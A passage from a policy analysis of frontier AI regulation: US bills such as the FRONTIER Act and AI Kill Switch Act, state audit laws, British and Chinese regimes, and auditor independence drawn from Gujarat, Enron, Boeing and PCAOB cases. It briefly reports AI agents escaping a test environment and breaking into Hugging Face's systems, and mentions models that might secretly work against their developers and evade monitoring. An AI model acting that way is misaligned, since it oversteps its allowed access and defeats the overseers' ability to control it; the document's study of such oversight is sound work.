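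The administration's other effort was a voluntary accord on safety controls, which Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so the committee would have none to enforce.

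### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace this mixture of voluntary tests and borrowed powers with a statute. Their proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model and on what grounds. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Power over a model | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use in an emergency | In House committees since July; one of its two authors is rewriting it |
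| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee since July |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Make release depend on following the NSA's recommendations | In House committees since November |
| Senate negotiations | Commerce secretary, perhaps with the courts | Demand proof of reasonable precautions; possibly block a release | No package had advanced by the pre-election recess |
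| Anthropic's draft | A court | Block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October; the company promised to rewrite part of it |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July, and it was referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would receive incident reports, license independent verification organizations and write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. These requirements would leave developers less freedom to write their own standard than the state laws do.

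Unlike California's law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines acceptable risk. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The principle is clear but very difficult to apply, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a new model will contribute to 50 deaths. A model with large enough commercial benefits could also pass the test while remaining quite dangerous.

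In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Each order would have to state the reasons and what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

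Anthropic lacked these protections in June. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. However, the bill might not have prevented the June order, since the Commerce Department could argue that a jailbreak with national security implications is a different ground for restricting a model.

The bill's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, fines for a single violation would take 200 days to cancel the gain in the earlier example, where a developer saves $200 million by skipping a safeguard. Breaking an emergency order would bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The summary describes no general power for officials to order a repair as a step between daily fines and emergency suspension, so repairs would depend largely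 on the corrective steps that licensed verifiers prescribe.

The AI Kill Switch Act would impose higher penalties, of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and report incidents within 15 days. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July break-in started inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might well not have covered it.

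The American AI Security Act, by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would make NSA reviews compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a review of up to 30 days, extendable by another 30, that would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. The developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations, but could also release it if the government missed its deadline.

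A deadline of this kind protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also makes the safeguard depend on how busy the agency is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same objection to a framework for compulsory CAISI evaluations, under which CAISI could not block a release. It argued that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release.

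Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the commerce secretary require a developer to prove it was taking reasonable precautions. The secretary could also send government auditors to test the developer's products. A developer could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. Reuters, which reported the discussions in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), could not establish what would count as reasonable.

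Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October, would require the government to prove to a court that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

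Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Senator Warner had already used that title for a different plan, under which NIST would lead a process to test and verify models (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

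The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill by the Texas Republican Morgan Luttrell, would set up a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. By design, the board could recommend changes but not impose them, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Such a board could complement a regulator by running something like a blameless postmortem, but it couldn't replace the regulator because developers would be free to ignore its advice.

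The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills it has not passed will lapse, so their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Trump would still have to sign any new bill, or both houses would need a two-thirds majority to override his veto. In September he suggested that existing powers were enough.

### Whether federal law should replace the state laws

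Congress can pass laws that override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. This matters more than usual for frontier AI because the states acted first.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

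Political pressure can work where legal authority is doubtful. In February the White House told a leader of Utah's state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill similar to California's. The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that the bill's Republican sponsor still went on to unseat a sitting state senator by a wide margin.

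Each new draft in Congress has proposed to override less state law. A June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state rules on developing AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. But these are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, and Trahan's office named all three laws as the clause's targets. State attorneys general would keep much of their enforcement work, since they could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for the federal penalties, but state legislatures could no longer set the rules in these areas.

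On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and by late November Trahan had not published a new bill text.

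A federal floor could be hard to apply. If a federal law required an outside audit but allowed a week for incident reports, New York's law, which requires reports within 72 hours but no audit, would be stricter on reporting and weaker on audits. Courts could compare the laws duty by duty, which would preserve the most protection but leave developers with the patchwork of rules they complain about.

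The choice also affects enforcement. If only the federal government can act, a company needs to win over only one administration, and a president who dislikes regulation can leave the law unenforced. With several enforcers, one can act when another won't. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued for a floor in a September letter to the Senate with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations. They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further.

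### Britain and China

The UK's AI Security Institute and China's internet regulator have nearly opposite designs. The British institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employs specialists who test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. They test by agreement with developers, and the institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, fix a fault or postpone a release.

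That matters less while developers want the tests. A government team that can draw on classified knowledge tells a company things it couldn't easily discover itself, and the company has less reason to withhold information when there are no penalties. But the developer decides what to provide and when. The institute can do nothing if a company stops cooperating, and that company may be the one that most needs testing.

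China requires companies to get clearance before releasing some generative AI services. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the regulator's acceptance of the filing works much like a licence. Officials can also demand explanations of the training data and the algorithm, order corrections, and suspend a service if the company refuses to make them.

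Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessments, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, draws a sample of at least 1,000, and passes if at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. Many of the risks concern political content, discrimination and privacy rather than help with weapons or loss of control. The rules also don't apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so the filing system would not cover an accident inside a laboratory, like the one in July.

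China's regulator has ample legal power and access to state secrets, but it is an arm of the Communist Party as well as the government, and nobody outside can review its judgment. Its system shows that a state can examine many models before release and still have a thriving AI industry. But the system was mainly built for purposes other than catching catastrophic risks, so it isn't evidence that such examinations catch them.

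### One specialist agency, existing regulators or the courts

Supporters of a new specialist agency tend to be on the left of American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would pause advanced AI development until there is a federal agency to protect the public. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring, and Representative Ro Khanna of California has called for a new federal agency and certification of new models, according to Semafor. Senators Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and Mark Warner have proposed an AI Safety Board. Schatz wants Congress to set rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

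The main argument for a single agency is that few people can evaluate a frontier model, and spreading them across several departments wastes their expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than building a private market of assessors. An agency that dealt with the same few companies for years would also learn which of them to trust.

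That closeness is also the main danger. Scholz expected that a single-industry agency would be the most likely to accept a weak bargain, and frontier AI companies are far richer and better connected than the polluters Scholz had in mind. A new agency could also be subject to political pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary for AI security, whose independence would depend largely on the secretary.

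Others prefer to use existing bodies. Trump goes furthest, holding that current law already gives the government adequate tools. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accepts the need for new rules but would have NIST write the safety standards. Gottheimer favours the NSA because outside testers lack its capacity and security clearances. Existing bodies can also start work immediately. The newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reported that the FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others on 30 September and planned to compel documents and testimony.

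Each of these bodies sees only part of the problem and has another job to do. The NSA collects intelligence and might want to keep a model's hacking ability for its own use. The Commerce Department, which most of the bills favour, exists partly to promote American business, and its record on AI chips is not reassuring. A New York Times investigation, which Lau and colleagues recount, found that Commerce agents spent months looking into a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure.

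Courts are the most independent of the three options. They have to give reasons and they hear both sides, which Makkai and Braithwaite's work on fairness suggests may help with compliance. Anthropic's draft and some of the Senate negotiators would give courts a role in deciding whether the government can block a model. But judges depend on the parties' experts for technical knowledge, and they move slowly. California sued OpenAI almost four months after the company admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. A court can grant an emergency injunction much faster, but only after someone has gathered enough evidence to request one.

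Most of the serious proposals combine an agency with a court, but they differ on which acts first. Under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model stays in use until the government wins in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can stop it immediately and the developer has to ask to have the order lifted, so a mistaken order could cost the developer weeks of revenue. When the possible harm is irreversible, it makes sense to let the agency act first, provided the order expires quickly and a judge can examine all the evidence, including classified material. Neither arrangement would have stopped the July break-in, because no official knew about it until it was over.

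## Independent auditors and the problem of who pays them

A private auditor reading OpenAI's test logs might have spotted the agent that reached the internet in late May, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. But an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it, and this conflict of interest has caused problems in several other industries.

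### What happens in an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for these audits. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check that uses deep access to non-public information to assess whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. Some of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess frontier models, so they have an interest in seeing the market for audits grow, but they also know better than most people where current assessments fall short.

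The auditor first settles the scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, instead of one product at a time. An auditor hired only to assess OpenAI's public products would have had no reason to look at the test in which the July break-in began.

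The auditor then needs access, which may include the model's inner workings, records of how the developer uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team can read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with four outside groups, which illustrate the work auditors do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models while they are still in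 training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff.

Auditors should do more than rerun the company's tests, and Brundage and colleagues want them to choose their own measures. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring will catch any agent that leaves a test environment. An auditor could read the monitoring code, stage some escapes to see how many set off an alarm, and check how managers responded to past alarms. The last check may well reveal the most, given that OpenAI missed warnings before the July break-in.

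When the auditor drafts its opinion, the developer can correct factual errors but has no say over the conclusions. The final report should explain what the auditor examined, how confident it is and what the developer ought to fix. The board, the executives and sometimes a regulator would receive the full text, while the public would get a summary without the sensitive details.

An auditor's opinion about a frontier developer can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing its models and the software around them. A yearly audit alone would therefore reveal little about a model released a month later. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when one of them changes. They would combine occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as safety culture, with a new assessment after every major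 release or serious incident and automated monitoring in between.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits that reach the same favourable conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. For example, one auditor might accept a developer's claim that the model it supplied is the same one customers will use, while another might check. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to accept without checking.

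| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly information from the company | How a particular system performs, if the company's information is right | The best existing practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
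| AAL-3 | Direct checks on more of what AAL-2 takes for granted | The same with more confidence, though deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks thorough enough to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

Audits at the lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch honest mistakes, which are common enough to make the audits worthwhile. Anthropic's July review found a misconfiguration that its staff had overlooked for months. But nobody can yet carry out an audit that would expose a determined liar. The lower levels suit firms that mean to comply, but firms like the 5% that Bowles guessed would always disobey in wartime could probably pass too. Until higher-level audits are possible, a regulator can't treat a clean audit as a substitute for whistleblowers, its own investigations or penalties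 for lying.

### What the laws say about auditors

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an audit. Because developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, the auditor will largely be checking a company against its own promises, and vague promises will make a clean opinion easier to get. Brundage and colleagues similarly say that audits need a meaningful set of standards.

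California does the reverse, regulating auditors without requiring developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, argued that industry could not be left to assess itself, as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, only registered auditors may check the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They must turn down work if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Each report must describe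 its limitations and the fixes needed, and auditors must keep their records for at least ten years. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

These rules could affect arrangements like Goodfire's. A group that helps a developer debug a model and later audits the same model may be evaluating its own work. The law wouldn't stop Goodfire from advising OpenAI, but it might stop Goodfire from also auditing a model it helped debug.

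The second law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary higher tier. An auditor that shows expertise in assessing AI risks can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO), a state-approved private body. An IVO must report every year on its methods, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence. Developers don't have to use an IVO, but one that does may have some advantage if it is later sued.

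On 18 September Newsom brought the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs and until 1 December 2027 to set up the registry. The order attaches the May date only to the part of the state code that deals with IVOs, though some summaries also give that date for the registry.

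The FRONTIER Act would give its federally licensed verifiers more power than either state gives auditors. An auditor under the Illinois law gives an opinion and advice, while a federal verifier could prescribe the corrective steps a developer must take, which is part of a regulator's job. The verifier's independence would therefore matter even more, since one worried about losing a client could prescribe the cheapest repair.

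### Why an auditor might go easy on a client

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them (CalMatters). This testimony is useful evidence because it describes a weakness in METR's own position. Bauer-Kahan has heard much the same from other evaluators, who worry about whether developers will give them access again, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Both accounts concern access as well as money, so a non-profit that charged nothing could still face this pressure, because it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

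Becker's comparison of gains and expected losses applies to auditors too. Suppose an auditor has five clients, each worth $2 million a year in profit, and expects to keep them for five years. Each client is then worth $10 million, and all five are worth $50 million. If a damning report carries a 50% chance of losing the client, honesty costs the auditor $5 million on average. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor its whole business, leniency costs $2.5 million on average, so a purely self-interested auditor would be lenient.

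A regulator could change the result by checking more of the auditor's work, since honesty becomes the auditor's better choice once the chance of exposure passes 10%. It could also take away the developer's power to drop the auditor. The auditor would then lose nothing by being honest, so even a small chance of exposure would make honesty the better choice.

Having many clients protects an auditor's independence less than one might expect. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounting, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than it earned from Enron. But the partners who handled the account depended on it heavily. An AI auditor would have only a handful of frontier developers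 as clients, so it would depend on each of them much more than Andersen as a whole depended on Enron.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI auditing to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes giving the money, and the job of accrediting evaluators, to a new intermediary between evaluators and companies.

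In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to let in several outside groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff and full control over what it publishes. This would make leniency riskier for each group, because another might report what it left out. It would also cost more, and the developer would still decide whom to invite.

Besides money from developers, auditors' outside ties and job moves can threaten their independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded a lot of research on AI risk. They worry that an auditor might be too harsh. People also move between the few organisations in the field. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment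 report on how California should implement its frontier AI law, have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction, although these are hard to impose when so few people can do the work.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether paying auditors differently makes them more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat had long required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and send the readings to the state's pollution control board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

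Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative over two years. They moved about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new system. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants by lottery, and a central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was well above what most plants had been paying. Soon after the audits, independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

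Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, while back-checks showed that 59% were. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a non-compliant plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the false reports were at least partly due to the incentives and not only to dishonest auditors.

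The plants in the new system responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants in the new system.

Honest audits reduced pollution without any increase in penalties, but they seem to have worked by making an existing threat more believable. The board could already close a plant or have its water and power cut off, and it tended to save these measures for the worst offenders, which were also the plants that cleaned up most. The experiment did not test what honest audits would achieve under a law without penalties.

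It also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the lottery, the central fund, the higher fee or the back-checks each contributed. Anyone who wants to copy only the cheapest part therefore can't know from these results how well it would work alone. Gujarat later adopted random assignment.

Frontier AI would be harder to audit in this way. A second engineer can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. If a second AI auditor finds a dangerous ability that the first one missed, the reason may be greater skill, so the disagreement wouldn't prove that anyone had been lenient. Back-checks would work better on plain facts, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described or kept the logs it promised to keep. A lottery also needs interchangeable auditors. The four groups that OpenAI signed up do different things, so a lottery could send an expert on monitoring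 to study training data.

### What California's experts proposed

Newsom's September order had also asked for advice on stronger measures, including whether large developers should have to let IVOs work inside their laboratories. The Government Operations Agency answered in November with recommendations it drew up with four outside experts. One of them was Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who has long argued for private regulators licensed by the government.

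The agency wants to require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards, so auditors would no longer check companies mainly against the companies' own promises. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give the regulator their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains. Verifiers would struggle to assess a training run continuously without spending a lot of time on site.

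The state could also revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or fell behind technically. The agency is more cautious about who should choose the auditor. It suggests that California consider having officials assign the evaluations, CalMatters reported. It also proposes a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service. That suggests developers would still pay for the audits even if the state picked the auditor.

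Having the state assign auditors would deal with most of the problem, because developers that can't dismiss their auditors have little power over them. It would work best alongside a legal right of access, since otherwise a developer could still reward friendly auditors by showing them more. None of this is binding yet, and California's legislators, who return on 7 December, would have to pass a new law to make it so.

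### Boeing and the limits of delegation

Aviation shows what can go wrong when the people checking a company's work are not independent of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long lacked the staff to examine every part of every new aircraft, so it allows manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing pays the employees who do this work at the company, and they report to Boeing managers.

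Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX, an updated airliner with new flight-control software called MCAS. The software could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, but key FAA staff did not learn how much it had changed. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings set off the software. The crashes killed 346 people.

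The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in its 2020 report on the aircraft that the FAA had delegated too much. The report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who did certification work. Of those who responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS.

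An outside auditor is more independent than a Boeing employee, so the comparison with frontier AI isn't exact. It fits best for verifiers who work inside a laboratory for years and come to see its deadlines as their own. Working on site gives verifiers better information but makes them somewhat less independent of the company. Rotating them regularly would help, although each new verifier would need time to learn how the laboratory works.

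The other failure was that FAA officials reviewed an early version of MCAS and did not properly reassess the stronger one. AI developers change their products far more often than aircraft makers do, which is a good argument for audit findings that expire when a model changes.

After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but added safeguards. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, gives them FAA advisers to consult, and penalises managers who interfere with their work. The FAA could hardly have managed without these employees, and a regulator with a small staff and several frontier developers to watch would be in the same position.

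### Inspecting the auditors

The United States also kept private auditors after Enron, and clients still pay them. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also requires a committee of independent directors, rather than management, to hire the auditor, and the partner in charge to hand over to someone else after five years.

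Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body supervised by the federal securities regulator, to inspect the auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years, reviewing the working papers from some of their audits. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on those companies, so an auditor or client that objects to its findings cannot cut off its funds.

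There is reasonable evidence that inspection improves audits. Some countries refused to let the board inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States, so researchers could compare auditors who faced inspection with those who did not. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

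The problem has not gone away. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support some part of its opinion. In 2024 the figure was 39%. Inspectors pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The inspectors' independence has also failed at times. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

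Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and they would rely on it to keep audits from becoming a box-ticking exercise. In California, the Government Operations Agency could grow into this role, since it will already keep the registry and approve the IVOs. Doing what the PCAOB does would be harder than checking forms and qualifications, because the agency would have to reopen finished audits and judge whether the evidence supported the opinion. That requires people about as skilled as the auditors.

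### Public or private auditors

If the government needs such people anyway, it could employ them to do the audits. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues looked at how nine high-risk fields divide auditing between public and private bodies, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing when the potential harm is large and uncertain, when safety is costly to verify, when the information is sensitive and when the industry has only a few companies.

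According to the paper, when a company chooses its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient so that the company will choose it again. If a public body appoints the auditor instead, the auditor wins more work by doing the job well. Government staff face public scrutiny and can obtain security clearances, but agencies are slow to hire and to change direction, while private firms can grow much faster.

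Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the tests that matter most for safety, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public oversight, would audit a company's governance and security and run the tests that need only ordinary use of the model.

Frontier AI seems to fit the conditions for heavy public involvement because there are few developers, the worst outcomes are severe, and testing whether a model can help make a weapon may produce information that nobody should sell. But the study describes what the nine fields do, not how well it works. Aviation is one of the fields with heavy public involvement, and regulators still certified the 737 MAX with an unsafe design.

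A government auditor can also come under political pressure. This is a reason to keep some private auditors even where the government has the skills to do the audits itself, because a second report is harder to suppress.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies a much larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that governments can't write detailed rules fast enough to keep up with AI, and that companies that regulate themselves have no democratic mandate. In their scheme, the government sets targets, such as a limit on a certain kind of accident, and licenses private regulators that can show they will meet them. Every developer must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government takes away the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the targets.

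The idea is attractive because it would give somebody a commercial reason to invent better ways of overseeing AI, which a civil service seldom does well. Several of the American proposals borrow from it. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers resemble licensed regulators, and so do the IVOs in California's November recommendations, since they would turn state standards into their own test procedures. Clark's company would be one of the customers, which explains some of the suspicion about the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

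Critics say this would repeat the bond-rating problem, with more at stake. If developers can choose among licensed regulators, the regulators may compete by being less strict. Europe has had a similar market for decades in medical devices, where manufacturers choose and pay a private "notified body" to certify them. One of these bodies certified the French company PIP, which filled its breast implants with industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the inspectors' announced visits. French officials exposed the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had put the implants into hundreds of thousands of women. The EU later made unannounced inspections compulsory.

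Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by monitoring results. That works when failures are frequent enough to compare. A government could compare the accident records of two firms that oversee self-driving cars, but AI catastrophes are too rare for it to rank AI regulators by how many their clients have caused. The government would have to judge those regulators on indirect measures, such as how often they miss problems that others find.

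The way governments pay private regulators could also undermine the scheme. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market as a game between developers and private regulators. In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch tends to fail. Developers learn to behave safely when regulators put in more effort, so there are fewer unsafe developers to catch, and regulators lose their reason to invest in better methods. The paper favours paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

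This resembles the Gujarat system, where auditors earned a guaranteed fee and faced back-checks. The government can't leave the market to notice when a regulator has missed something. Officials have to find the failure themselves or hear about it from someone else.

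## Incident reports, self-disclosure and whistleblowers

A regulator of frontier AI depends heavily on what developers and their staff choose to tell it. Radar can show that an aircraft has left its assigned altitude, and neighbours can see a chimney smoking, but a frontier model usually misbehaves inside its developer's own computers, where outsiders see nothing unless the model breaks into someone else's computers. With about five companies to watch, the regulator also can't learn much from statistics.

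Developers know that officials can use a report against them. California's complaint against OpenAI cites incidents that the company had begun to disclose voluntarily, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their own AI systems, and their lawyers have presumably read the complaint. A reporting system therefore has to make it safer for a company to tell the regulator about a breach than to keep quiet, while still attaching some consequence to the breach itself.

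### What developers have to report

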